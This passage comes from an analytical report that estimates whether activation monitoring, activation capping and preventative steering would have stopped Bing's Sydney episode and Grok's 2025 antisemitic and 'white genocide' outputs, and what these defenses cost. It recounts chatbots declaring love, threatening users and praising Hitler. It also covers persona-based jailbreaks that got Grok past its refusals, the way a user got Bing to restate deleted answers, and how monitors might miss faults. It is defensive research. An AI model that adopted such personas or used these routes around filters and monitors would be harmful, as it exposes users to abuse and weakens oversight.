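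Even without capping, Microsoft could have run a simpler and useful check by measuring where Bing's default persona fell along the leading direction of variation among role-played characters. That direction does not depend on the default persona. In the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, the default Assistant lay almost at the sober end of it. If Bing's default had been far from that end, closer to the romantics and tricksters, Microsoft would have learned before the launch that it did not yet have a good persona to protect.

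### An alarm that nobody answered

Monitoring would probably have detected the change in Bing's persona during its conversation with Roose. If the search persona was Bing's normal state, Bing's projection on the Assistant Axis should have dropped when it began describing its shadow self. A monitor might have detected the change later if Bing's emotional answers about its rules had already shifted the baseline.

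Bing already had something like an alarm, though. Microsoft's classifiers checked text for harmful content, and in Roose's conversation three answers disappeared before the declaration of love. Each time, Bing showed a short apology and the conversation continued. Twice, Roose asked about the missing text and got Bing to discuss the same subject in a different form. If the first deletion had also ended the session, Sydney would not have declared its love in that conversation.

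An activation monitor could have caught cases that the classifiers missed. The classifiers reacted to lists of crimes but not to a chatbot telling a married man that he didn't love his wife. But the monitor would have needed to do more than delete one answer. Automatically starting a new session would have worked, since it would have removed Sydney's earlier answers from the context.

If Sydney was close to the model's default persona, a monitor for departures from that default would have detected little. A persona vector for hostility or possessiveness avoids this problem because it does not depend on the default. Microsoft could have used such a vector to compare Bing with ChatGPT, if OpenAI had given it access to both models' activations and someone had thought to measure that trait.

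Microsoft had a chance to anticipate the problem. Scott told Roose that problems like his were "impossible to discover in the lab", and Ribas wrote, as Kniskern reports, that two weeks with real users had taught Microsoft more than several months in the lab. But Gupta was apparently a real user, and the complaint was on Microsoft's own forum in November. According to a Mastodon post quoted by Mollman, the service representative who replied had no idea what was going on. A measurement of the model's activations would not have helped if it had gone to the same representative.

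### Little for preventative steering to prevent

If Roose's questions or a search result changed Bing's persona, the fine-tuning examples had not taught it the bad trait, so preventative steering would have had nothing to block.

The method does not fit the theory of incomplete post-training much better. Adding a vector for hostility during fine-tuning can reduce the pressure to become hostile, but it does not supply the missing examples of how to handle an argument calmly. Strong steering can leave a model with less of a trait than it started with, so it might have somewhat weakened a hostile character inherited from pre-training. But the experiments that showed this used examples that strongly displayed the trait, and Microsoft presumably did not have such examples.

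Preventative steering would have been more relevant if Sydney had learned its manner from the sample dialogues. Bing told Roose that its rules helped it to be "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging". Writers trying to meet that standard might have filled the dialogues with emoji and feelings, and a model could have generalized from them to a needy or volatile character. This is speculation, since the training data is not public. Even if it is right, rewriting the dialogues would have been easier than steering against them, and the company would have had to notice the problem either way.

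### Five turns per session

Microsoft's own remedy was much simpler. About two weeks after the launch, it limited users to five turns (one user message and one reply each) per session and 50 per day, according to O'Donnell's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*. The company soon raised the limits, but in April it still described them as its way of addressing "conversational drift".

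With the original limit, Roose's session would have ended after he asked to see Bing's rules, ten messages before he mentioned Jung. Thompson's questions about von Hagen would have ended just before he told Bing to pretend to be Sydney. Either man could have opened a new session with his most provocative question, but he would have lacked the long exchange that made Sydney cooperative, and no answer could have built on more than four earlier ones.

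The limit did not address problems caused by a search result in the first turn, and a chatbot can insult a user over *Avatar* in fewer than five turns. Microsoft had to rely on its other changes for these cases. Mollman reports that by late February, Bing was also politely refusing to continue when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Because Microsoft made several changes so close together, it is unclear from any later improvement which of them worked or whether long conversations had been the main cause.

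The restriction also affected many harmless conversations. Microsoft told Fortune that 90% of Bing conversations had fewer than 15 messages (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*), so up to 10% had 15 or more. A five-turn limit would have cut those off, along with some of the shorter ones. Activation capping would have let all of them continue. But a turn limit doesn't require finding the right direction in a new model, and it works even when the default persona is bad. The limit was probably the better choice for a company that had to act within days.

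### How likely each defense was to work

The estimates below assume that Microsoft had each method working at launch, and that a monitor's alarm would have started a new session before the user saw the answer. They are judgments rather than measurements, because no one outside the two companies has been able to run the experiment.

| Defense | Chance of preventing Roose's Sydney | Chance of preventing short exchanges like von Hagen's |
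|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 70% | 35% |
| Activation capping | 55% | 30% |
| Preventative steering | 10% | 10% |

The estimate for capping in Roose's case depends mostly on the default persona. There is perhaps a 60% chance that Bing's ordinary answers were good enough to define a useful axis. If they were, capping would have had about an 80% chance of preventing the declaration of love, and if not, about 20%. The overall chance is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Accepting Gwern's account in full would mean lowering the 60% figure, and reliable information about how the companies trained the model could change the result substantially in either direction.

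Monitoring does better than capping because it only has to detect a problem, while capping also has to produce a good answer. Monitoring could also use a vector for a specific trait if the axis were unreliable. Its advantage disappears if the alarm only deletes a message, as Bing's filter did. The figures for short exchanges are low because it is doubtful that either method would detect a cold, bureaucratic threat, and they are the least certain in the table. The figure for preventative steering is the most certain, because the method could have done little about any of the likely causes of Sydney's behavior.

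## Would these defenses have stopped Grok in May and July 2025?

xAI, Grok's developer, gave a specific cause for each of three failures in 2025. It blamed altered instructions in May and again in early July, and a web search for a smaller fault in Grok 4 soon afterwards. None of these explanations involves a long conversation that slowly changed the chatbot's persona. If they are right, a defense could have helped only by holding Grok in character against instructions from the company that ran it, or against text that Grok had just found online.

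### The replies about South Africa

Early on May 14, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked it about other things. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, notes that a South African court and experts have rejected the claim that such a genocide took place. When a baseball podcast asked for shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok gave them and then moved on to attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that Grok also briefly answered a question about how often HBO had changed its name, then turned to the same subject.

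Grok's replies could be dry in tone. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes a reply to a question about a baseball player's salary, in which Grok called the claim "highly debated" and named a group that reported high murder rates. The replies stopped within a few hours.

xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, without authorization, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company's review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

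xAI did not name the person or disclose the wording. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports Grok's own version, in which the prompt required it to accept the genocide as real and to mention it "even if the query is unrelated". A chatbot can invent a description of its prompt, but this one fits what users saw. Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives", and xAI attributed that answer to the same change.

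This was the second political edit in three months. In February, an xAI engineer had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. DiResta's *We're All Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This* used the May episode to argue for audit trails. xAI promised additional checks on prompt changes and constant monitoring of Grok's answers. According to IT-Online, xAI also began publishing its prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change.

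### Sixteen hours in July

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to the published prompt encouraging "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a separate update to the code behind the @grok account began adding instructions that xAI had stopped using. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces three lines from these instructions, including "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

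80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a documentary reconstruction of the episode, quotes another, "You are maximally based and truth-seeking AI". "Based" is internet slang for saying what you think no matter who objects, and people often use it to praise right-wing provocation.

That morning in Poland, users noticed that Grok had begun answering political questions with obscene insults. Around 8 a.m. Pacific time, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Grok commented on the surname with "every damn time", and when users asked what it meant, it claimed that people with Jewish surnames were often behind extreme left-wing hatred.

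Screenshots spread, and users competed to get worse answers. Grok named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with the problem, wrote rape fantasies about the left-wing commentator Will Stancil and called itself MechaHitler, a name from a video game. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in one hour, according to the lawmakers' letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper. xAI turned off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m.

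Four days later, xAI apologized and said the old instructions had led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. The company had deleted the code responsible and restructured the system. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs told lawmakers that the cause was "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider.

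### Was the model independent of the problem?

xAI's claim that the July cause was independent of the underlying model matters here because preventative steering acts only on training. The timing supports the company. On July 7, Grok was still giving neutral answers to the sort of political question that drew obscenities the next day. Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, also passes on reports that the Grok available in a private tab behaved normally throughout. New instructions can change one channel overnight and leave the other alone.

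The comparison would be stronger if both channels ran the same model. 80,000 Hours finds decent evidence that xAI had quietly put a reasoning model, presumably Grok 4, on X that weekend. If so, the public and private versions of Grok may have differed in weights as well as prompts.

The critics mainly argue that the instructions were too mild to explain Grok's behavior. Mowshowitz was very confident that adding a line like the one on political incorrectness, published that weekend, to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar, and he thought fine-tuning was the most likely explanation. But he was writing on July 9, before xAI disclosed the instructions to imitate a post's tone. Those instructions are a much better explanation when the post comes from a neo-Nazi.

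xAI kept a version of the published line in its revised prompt after the episode, with a stricter demand for evidence, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company evidently did not think that line was the main cause.

Other evidence is harder for xAI to explain. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange that he places before the worst posts. A user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and Grok answered that Jewish executives dominated the studios and cited unnamed critics on their influence. Historian Angus Johnston, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, called the company's explanation "easily falsified". According to KnowTechie, he pointed to hateful posts that Grok had made without provocation. The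 instruction not to fear giving offense could explain some of those posts, but the instruction to imitate a thread's tone could not.

Musk's comments point to both the system prompt and the underlying model. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he blamed "a system prompt regression". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post from July 12, the day of the apology, in which he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was complaining about left-wing answers as well as MechaHitler, but if the prompt could not correct the model's politics, the model contributed to the result.

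xAI was also trying to change those politics through training. Internal documents described in *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* had staff mark examples of "woke ideology" in training data, though they also advised staff to avoid racism and antisemitism. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, mentions speculation that xAI had trained Grok on replies to Musk's request for "divisive facts". He adds a theory of his own, that Grok had learned to imitate Musk.

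Both sides could be partly right, because a prompt can bring out behavior that training made possible. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts like Grok's brought out misalignment in GPT-4.1 only after the model had been trained on insecure code.

There is around a 90% chance that the old instructions triggered the July episode, and about a 50% chance that training also made the answers much worse than another model's would have been. If it did, xAI's phrase would be true of the trigger but misleading about the outcome.

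### A false claim in an ordinary voice

Activation capping would almost certainly have failed in May, because the altered prompt gave Grok a claim to repeat and did not assign it a character. A model can insert a paragraph about South African farmers into an answer about baseball while keeping a neutral, factual tone, and the Assistant Axis measures something closer to tone than to truth or relevance.

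Developers also train the Assistant to carry out operators' instructions. Lu and colleagues chose their capping settings partly by using IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions. A cap that does well on this benchmark leaves the model just as able to follow a bad instruction.

The doubts about the Holocaust are a slightly stronger case for capping, since a conspiracy theorist is further from the Assistant than a baseball statistician is. But a cautious analyst might also write that "numbers can be manipulated". If the cap changed Grok's style without changing its instructions, the answer might have become more polite but no more accurate.

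### The July instructions as a role

The old instructions in July were closer to the prompts on which researchers tested capping, because they gave Grok a character to play, although a vaguer one than the head of a trafficking ring. They described a "maximally based" AI that was unafraid to offend and wrote just like a human. Grok was given this character before the first word of every reply, so it didn't have to drift into it.

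Grok's character also seems to lie in the direction these defenses counter, away from the default Assistant. Lu and colleagues compared 240 trait vectors with the default Assistant's average activation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the five least similar traits were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant, which roughly describe Grok's manner that day. Irreverent and flippant were also among the bottom five in Qwen 3 32B. The result is more mixed in Gemma 2 27B, whose list included petty and zealous but also poetic and romantic.

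One of Lu and colleagues' examples is especially relevant because it concerns bigoted opinions rather than instructions for a crime. They cast Llama as an author who wanted to subjugate women and asked it how institutions should account for women's limitations. Without steering, Llama recommended restricting women to advisory roles in politics, but with constant steering toward the Assistant, it recommended training programs and efforts to address bias and stereotypes. Capping pushes in the same direction, but more gently.

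Activation capping is also well suited to the jailbreak that produced Grok's rape fantasies about Stancil. Grok refused at first, but users got around this by asking for a hypothetical story in which it played a powerlifter. This is an ordinary persona-based jailbreak, and capping made such attacks much less effective in the experiments.

But a large share of attacks still worked in those experiments, and Grok had a huge audience trying to provoke it. One post praising Hitler is enough to cause a scandal, and a 60% reduction would still have left about 40 repetitions of the neo-Nazi trope in the hour when Grok used it most.

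Capping might have done better than that suggests, because earlier posts helped cause later ones. Screenshots brought in more people, and 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok may have found its own notorious replies when searching X. In a rough model where each hateful reply leads to 0.9 more on average, one initial reply grows to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If a cap stops 60% of hateful replies at every step, the initial number falls to 0.4 and each reply leads to only 0.36 more. The total is then 0.4/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.6, a 94% reduction. If users would have kept trying regardless of what others had obtained, the reduction stays at 60%.

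A cap would also have affected some antisemitic replies more than others. One of Grok's replies about Jewish surnames, "Truth ain't always comfy", is slangy and sneering. Its answer about Hollywood reads like a research summary that cites unnamed critics. The first is probably well below a typical minimum on the Assistant Axis, while the second may be above it. A cap could even have turned replies of the first kind into the second kind, which are less unpleasant to read but may persuade more people.

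### A chatbot meant to be irreverent

Capping activations in every conversation would have damaged personas that xAI deliberately offered. The company introduced Grok as a chatbot with "a rebellious streak", and Musk wrote that it loved sarcasm, as Read recounts. The prompts xAI published in May described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Later in the summer, users obtained the prompts for Grok's optional characters, including "a crazy conspiracist" who spends a lot of time on the forum 4chan, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*.

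The cap's effect on Grok's ordinary voice would have depended on where that voice came from. Read thought the jokes were a thin layer over an obliging chatbot, and compared Grok to an anxious butler under orders to be rude. If Read was right, the axis would have pointed toward the obliging chatbot, and the cap would have removed the rudeness. If training had instead made irreverence part of Grok's default persona, the axis would have pointed partly toward irreverence, and the cap would have had the same problem as one built on Sydney.

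If the butler theory is right, xAI could have lowered the minimum to leave room for sarcasm, but this would have worked only if sarcasm and hatred are far enough apart on the axis. The projections below are invented to show the difficulty.

| Reply | Projection | With a minimum of 8 | With a minimum of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual answer | 10 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Bigotry in the style of a research summary | 9 | unchanged | unchanged |
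| Sarcastic joke that xAI wants | 5 | raised by 3 | unchanged |
| Sneering hateful reply | 4 | raised by 4 | raised by 0.5 |

The higher minimum suppresses both the joke and the sneer, and the lower one barely affects either. The angel and the demon have similar positions in Lu and colleagues' results, which suggests that the real gap could be this small.

A better choice for Grok might be a ceiling on a narrower direction. Lu and colleagues note that the capping formula can also enforce a maximum. If u is a unit persona vector for hatred of ethnic groups, the rule becomes:

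h′ = h − u · max(⟨h, u⟩ − τ, 0)

With a ceiling of 4, capping subtracts 2u from the activations of a reply that scores 6 and leaves a sarcastic reply that scores 3 unchanged. The ceiling would apply to hatred in any style if the vector captured the attitude and not just the vocabulary. It would need testing on replies that discuss antisemitism to criticize it, since those might also score high. The jailbreak results for the Assistant Axis provide little evidence of how well such a ceiling would work.

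### Who would have switched it on?

Microsoft did not want Sydney to threaten anyone, so it had good reason to use a defense that worked. xAI's position was more complicated because it wanted Grok to be less like other chatbots, and an operator controls an activation cap just as it controls the system prompt.

In May, an independent cap might have been a useful check on the employee who edited the prompt, if that person couldn't also turn off the cap. But capping doesn't address the kind of edit that employee made. In July, nobody seems to have intended to use the old instructions, so a cap adjusted to the approved version of Grok would have served xAI's wishes. The cap could still have failed if the faulty code had also loaded old settings for it.

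A cap could have stopped the July episode only if xAI had kept it on until then. The default Assistant in the tested models is diplomatic and patient, and Musk had already complained that Grok repeated what the mainstream media said. If employees had turned on a cap that made Grok answer more like other assistants, they would probably have had to defend it to him. xAI also had few people to make that case. 80,000 Hours counted two dedicated safety researchers at the company and no published safety research at the time of the episode.

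xAI would more likely have set the minimum low enough to keep Grok's voice, or used the cap only in Grok's more formal settings. The public @grok account, where wit gets attention, would have had the weakest protection despite having the most hostile users.

### An alarm during the night

Monitoring suits the July episode better than capping, because one change affected every reply at once. The average reading on the Assistant Axis should have dropped noticeably within minutes of the 11 p.m. update.

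Some of the change in the average would have come from the mix of users, as Europeans woke up and Americans went to bed. xAI could have avoided this by sending the live system the same few hundred test posts every ten minutes and comparing the readings, since any lasting shift would then have to come from the system. However, the weekend's deliberate change to the prompt would also have set off an alarm, and engineers who had just approved a more provocative Grok might have accepted the new level as normal.

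An alarm in the night would have come before the Steinberg post, which drew in the crowd, and would have recorded when the problem began. According to 80,000 Hours, xAI still did not know about the code change when it turned off the replies the next afternoon. A sharp drop at 11 p.m. would have led engineers straight to whatever had just changed.

Someone would still have had to act on a monitor's alert. xAI had promised constant monitoring after the May episode, yet its staff did not notice the July problem until the next morning. The company says it began investigating immediately, but Grok kept posting text until 3:13 p.m., more than three hours later even if staff first saw the bad replies at noon. A monitor would have helped most if it could pause the account or restore the previous version without waiting for a decision.

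Monitoring persona directions would have been a poor way to detect the May fault. The replies kept an ordinary tone, and a developer probably wouldn't have prepared a vector for changing the subject to South Africa. The added instruction might have shifted the readings slightly, but even a prompt's length can do that, so an engineer might have dismissed the change. A program that counted repeated phrases in unrelated replies would have found the problem quickly.

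### When training is the cause

Preventative steering could not have affected the instruction added at 3:15 a.m. in May, because the model had already been trained. It is relevant to the July episode only if the critics are right about training, and then only for some kinds of training.

Preventative steering would have had its best chance if xAI had used supervised fine-tuning on provocative political replies. xAI would have wanted Grok to learn the opinions without the hatred that often accompanies them online. Steering with a vector for ethnic hatred during training might have achieved this if the hatred was only a by-product of training on the replies, but it would have done much less if the replies were openly hateful. The method can also block harmless habits, so it would probably have weakened some of the political change xAI wanted.

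Musk suggested that the problem was "garbage" at the foundation-model level, which would mean it came from pre-training. The published experiments apply preventative steering to fine-tuning and give no evidence that it would work on the trillions of words in a pre-training dataset. Preventative steering also wouldn't have stopped Grok from imitating Musk unless someone had anticipated that behavior and made a vector for it.

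### Grok 4 and its surname

When asked about its surname, Grok 4 answered with the MechaHitler meme, which shows that one episode can supply material for the next. *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently* (Willison, 2025) quotes xAI's explanation and the change it made. The new instruction said that third-party sources about Grok's identity "cannot be trusted" and told the model to rely on what it already knew about itself. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

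Capping would probably not have helped. Grok 4 handled a factual question it could not answer as an assistant would, and calmly reporting a wrong search result would not necessarily push its activations below the cap's minimum on the axis. There is a small chance that a cap would have strengthened the model's identification as an AI enough for it to reject the name, since steering in the opposite direction weakened that identification in the models Lu and colleagues tested.

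A monitor would have had only a short answer to check, and the model did not need to become hateful to write it. A simple test before release that asked the model about its name and maker could have exposed the search behavior, but it might have missed the meme because the meme was only days old.

### Checking the instructions instead

Bad text in the prompt caused the May episode and triggered the one in July, so the most direct remedy is to control that text. A company can require a second person to approve each change and have the software reject any prompt that does not match the approved version. This check would have blocked the May edit, unless the person responsible could also disable the check.

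The July problem would have been slightly harder to catch. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that a line xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts, and noted that xAI was updating the public copy by hand. A reviewer who read every published change would have missed the problem. The check has to compare the approved text with the complete prompt that reaches the model, including anything added by other code. Such a check would have found the extra instructions on the first request.

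Rollback limits the damage when review fails. Software that keeps the last working version can restore it in seconds, before anyone knows which line is at fault. In July, the company spent time removing lines one by one and testing the results. That is sensible research, but it can wait until the old version is back. Trying each change on a small share of traffic would also help, since far fewer people would see a fault that affected only 1% of replies.

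These measures don't require access to activations or make the model less capable, but they enforce whatever the company approves. Review would not have stopped the weekend's line about political incorrectness, because xAI added it on purpose, and review could not have stopped Musk from approving something worse. A cap would have protected users from such a decision only if he had also left the cap alone.

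Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that on the evening of July 8, xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. A filter on the finished text has the advantage of leaving the persona unchanged. It could have blocked praise of Hitler while letting sarcasm through, and xAI would not have had to choose an axis or a minimum.

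### An experiment with the published instructions

An outside researcher could test much of this by running the July instructions on an open model with and without capping. xAI has published several lines of those instructions and its standard prompts, and 80,000 Hours links to a copy of the full set. Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B are the obvious choices because Lu and colleagues have already found the axis and capping settings for each.

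The researcher would collect threads from X, some harmless and some containing hateful posts, and have the model write the next reply under four conditions:

- the standard prompt without a cap
- the standard prompt with a cap
- the July instructions without a cap
- the July instructions with a cap

Distinguishing a 10% rate of hateful replies from a 5% rate takes about 435 independent replies per condition, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance. Replies to the same thread are not independent, so the test should use many threads. The judge also needs instructions written for hate speech, because the ones used in the jailbreak tests were not written for it. People should check a sample of the judge's ratings. Scoring humor separately would show how much of Grok's intended voice the cap removes.

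The two conditions without a cap would also help settle the dispute about the cause. If ordinary open models turn hateful under the July instructions, that would support xAI's explanation. If they stay polite even in hateful threads, Grok's own training probably contributed. Dubiński and colleagues' result for the original GPT-4.1 is weak evidence for the second outcome, but they did not place the model in a neo-Nazi's thread and tell it to match the tone.

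A test on Grok itself would be better. Researchers could measure an Assistant Axis in Grok 2, whose weights are public, although it is a large model to run. Grok 3 was more likely the model behind the May episode, but xAI had still not released its weights in February 2026. The May instruction is also missing, so researchers would have to reconstruct it from Grok's description of it. That description is good enough to test whether a capped model repeats a false claim on command.

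### Chances for each episode

The first three rows of this table assume that xAI had the defense running and that an alarm would have paused the replies or alerted someone who could pause them. Prompt review, in the last row, means an automatic check of the complete prompt. "Prevented" means that too few bad replies reached users to cause a public scandal.

| Defense | May, South Africa | July 8, MechaHitler | Grok 4's surname |
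|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Unlikely, 15% | Probably, 60% | Unlikely, 10% |
| Activation capping | Almost certainly not, 5% | Probably not, 35% | Unlikely, 10% |
| Preventative steering | No, 1% | Unlikely, 10% | No, 2% |
| Enforced prompt review | Very probably, 85% | Probably, 75% | Unlikely, 5% |

The figure for capping in July depends on how strict a cap xAI would have accepted. A cap strict enough to make Grok serious might have had a 55% chance of preventing the scandal, and one loose enough to keep the sarcasm about 20%. If there was a 60% chance that xAI would have chosen the loose cap, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.34. This is the least certain number in the table, and the experiment above could easily change it by 20 points. It also assumes that xAI would have been willing to use a cap on the public account. If the chance of that was one in five, the estimate falls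 to about 7%.

Monitoring would have had about a 60% chance of stopping the July episode, assuming an 85% chance of detecting the change overnight and a 70% chance of then acting before the crowd arrived. The 70% may be too high, because the company kept Grok posting for hours after it saw the problem.

The 10% estimate for preventative steering is the product of three guesses: a 50% chance that training contributed substantially, a 50% chance that it did so through fine-tuning, and a 40% chance that steering would then have removed enough of the hatred. New information about how xAI trained Grok could raise or lower that figure considerably. The estimates for May are the firmest because they depend mainly on the fact that a false claim is not a persona.

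## What do these defenses cost?

Using activation capping or steering to prevent rare failures also changes a model's ordinary answers, so even a small loss of ability matters. With preventative steering, the main measured drawback is that the model learns less of what the developer wanted to teach. Monitoring leaves the answers unchanged, and its only drawbacks are the computing time it takes and the trouble false alarms cause.

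### Benchmark scores under capping

Lu and colleagues ran four standard tests on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with the cap active at every token.

| Test | Problems | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | Following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |
| MMLU Pro | 1,400 | Knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects |
| GSM8k | 1,000 | Grade-school math word problems |
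| EQ-Bench | 171 | Judging how strongly characters in a dialogue feel various emotions |

The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's "soft skills". After comparing scores with and without the cap, they concluded that the chosen settings had no impact on performance in either model. Some settings slightly raised a few scores.

These tests could still have missed a small loss. If a model answers 70% of 1,400 questions correctly, the score has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and the shorter tests are less precise. The researchers also used these scores, like the jailbreak results, to choose the settings. They added up the percentage changes on the four tests, so a 3% gain in math could cancel out a 3% loss in emotional understanding.

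The software that runs the model may affect benchmark scores as much as the cap does. For a side experiment on the leading principal component, the researchers switched to vLLM, a faster program for running language models. Scores were consistently 2% to 3% worse than with their usual software, and capping appeared to lower them more, particularly in Qwen. The researchers attribute the difference to vLLM. A company that serves millions of users needs fast software, so it would have to repeat the benchmarks on its own system.

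### Steering at every token

In Anthropic's experiments, subtracting a persona vector while a model was in use could lower its score on MMLU, a related but easier test than MMLU Pro, while preventative steering caused little or no loss. The company found the first result unsurprising, "given we're tampering with its brain", and wrote that its earlier steering research had found similar side effects.

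The loss makes sense because subtraction also alters harmless answers. Suppose a model's projection on the "evil" vector usually stays between −1 and 1 while it solves math problems. Subtracting 4 moves the projection to between −5 and −3, a range in which the later layers were rarely trained to do math.

A correction that applies only below a threshold should avoid most of this damage. If the model's activations stay above the threshold while it answers math questions, the correction doesn't change its computation. This argument depends on where ordinary text falls relative to the threshold and on how large the corrections are.

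These results are not enough to rank capping against preventative steering, because Anthropic tested preventative steering with a different test and on far smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### When a threshold helps

A more direct comparison comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They used malicious system prompts to make Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B dishonest or dismissive, then steered the models back toward honesty or compassion in three ways:

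- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- The target method changes only tokens below a threshold and moves them all to one fixed projection.
- The mirror method also changes only tokens below the threshold, but the correction grows with the token's distance from it. At strength 1, a token that was 3 below the threshold ends up 3 above it.

At half strength, the mirror method would do the same as capping, moving each low token exactly to the threshold. The table below shows what each method adds to a token's projection in a made-up example with a threshold of 5, a target of 9 and uniform steering of 3.

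| Original projection | Uniform | Target | Mirror, strength 1 | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.9 | 3 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The middle row shows that the target method makes a large correction to a token barely below the threshold, even though the token needs almost none. If much of a model's ordinary text falls just below the threshold, the target method can do more damage than uniform steering.

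This happened in Llama. The table shows how far each method restored the trait, which another language model scored from 0 to 100, and how the same steering affected MMLU accuracy.

| Method | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
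| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Herbster and colleagues traced the 16-point loss under the target method to neutral text, such as exam questions, that fell below the honesty threshold. The target was also 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer. The target method did not reduce Qwen's capability in this way.

The mirror method did the least damage to the model, but it restored less honesty than the others. Uniform steering did much more damage at higher strengths. With strong compassion steering, MMLU accuracy fell below 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

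A loss of ability can also make a defense look more effective than it is. In a version of the social game Among Us, two "impostors" have to deceive the other players to win. Steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The target method had considerably reduced this model's capability, although the researchers say neither method measurably did so and attribute both increases to honesty rather than worse play. The mirror method's result is better evidence that honesty made the difference.

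These results are mostly encouraging for capping. The mirror method worked best at strength 4 for honesty and 3 for compassion, so its corrections were eight and six times as large as a cap's would be for the same shortfall. Yet it lowered MMLU accuracy by only about 3 points in one case and almost not at all in the other. The proportional rule may also explain why Lu and colleagues could set their threshold near the Assistant's typical projection without lowering their benchmark scores.

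The comparison is limited because Herbster and colleagues steered one layer at a time along directions for honesty and compassion, while capping acts on 8 or 16 layers along the Assistant Axis. Small corrections at many layers could add up.

### Costs that the benchmarks could miss

Capping matters most in long, emotional or imaginative conversations, but the benchmarks are mostly short problems with clear answers. These problems suit the Assistant well, and a dull model would probably score as high on them as an interesting one.

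#### Long conversations

Herbster and colleagues tested steering over several turns by having one copy of a model play the user and another the assistant. In 40 conversations with a distressed user, uniform steering made Llama's answers more repetitive and less coherent. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. With the mirror method, that share stayed stable.

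Repetition was one of Sydney's most obvious faults, so a defense that causes it could still leave conversations strange. The mirror result suggests that capping would do better than uniform steering, but the capping experiments replayed too few conversations to measure this.

#### Fiction and role-play

Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from the Assistant, so a cap would often act on answers that need an unusual voice. Lu and colleagues give an example from constant steering. The unsteered model, speaking as a cannibal, explains how a person's age and diet affect their flavor. The steered model replies that it is "not appropriate to glorify or encourage cannibalism" and recommends academic journals.

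A jailbreak test that counts only harmful answers will record that change as a success, even though a horror writer would call it a failure. The cap has no information about whether the user is a writer or someone attempting a jailbreak. Capping is a milder intervention than constant steering, and capped models kept their assigned roles in the case studies, so less fiction may be lost. Even a smaller loss would be a serious problem for a company that sells AI companions or writing tools.

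#### Reasoning and tool use

Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on a hard problem, which gives a cap many more chances to cause an error. If corrections caused one error in every 10,000 tokens, a 200-token answer would have a 2% chance of containing one, but 10,000 tokens of reasoning would have a 63% chance. Models can notice and fix mistakes as they reason, so errors would affect the final answer less often than that.

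Tool use adds another risk, since one wrong character can make a command to another program fail. The IFEval result is mildly reassuring because that test also demands exact formats. Coding conversations stayed close to the Assistant persona, so the corrections would probably be small. But a model that carries out a task over many steps has to plan, read error messages and recover from failures, and none of the four benchmarks tests this.

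#### Warmth toward distressed users

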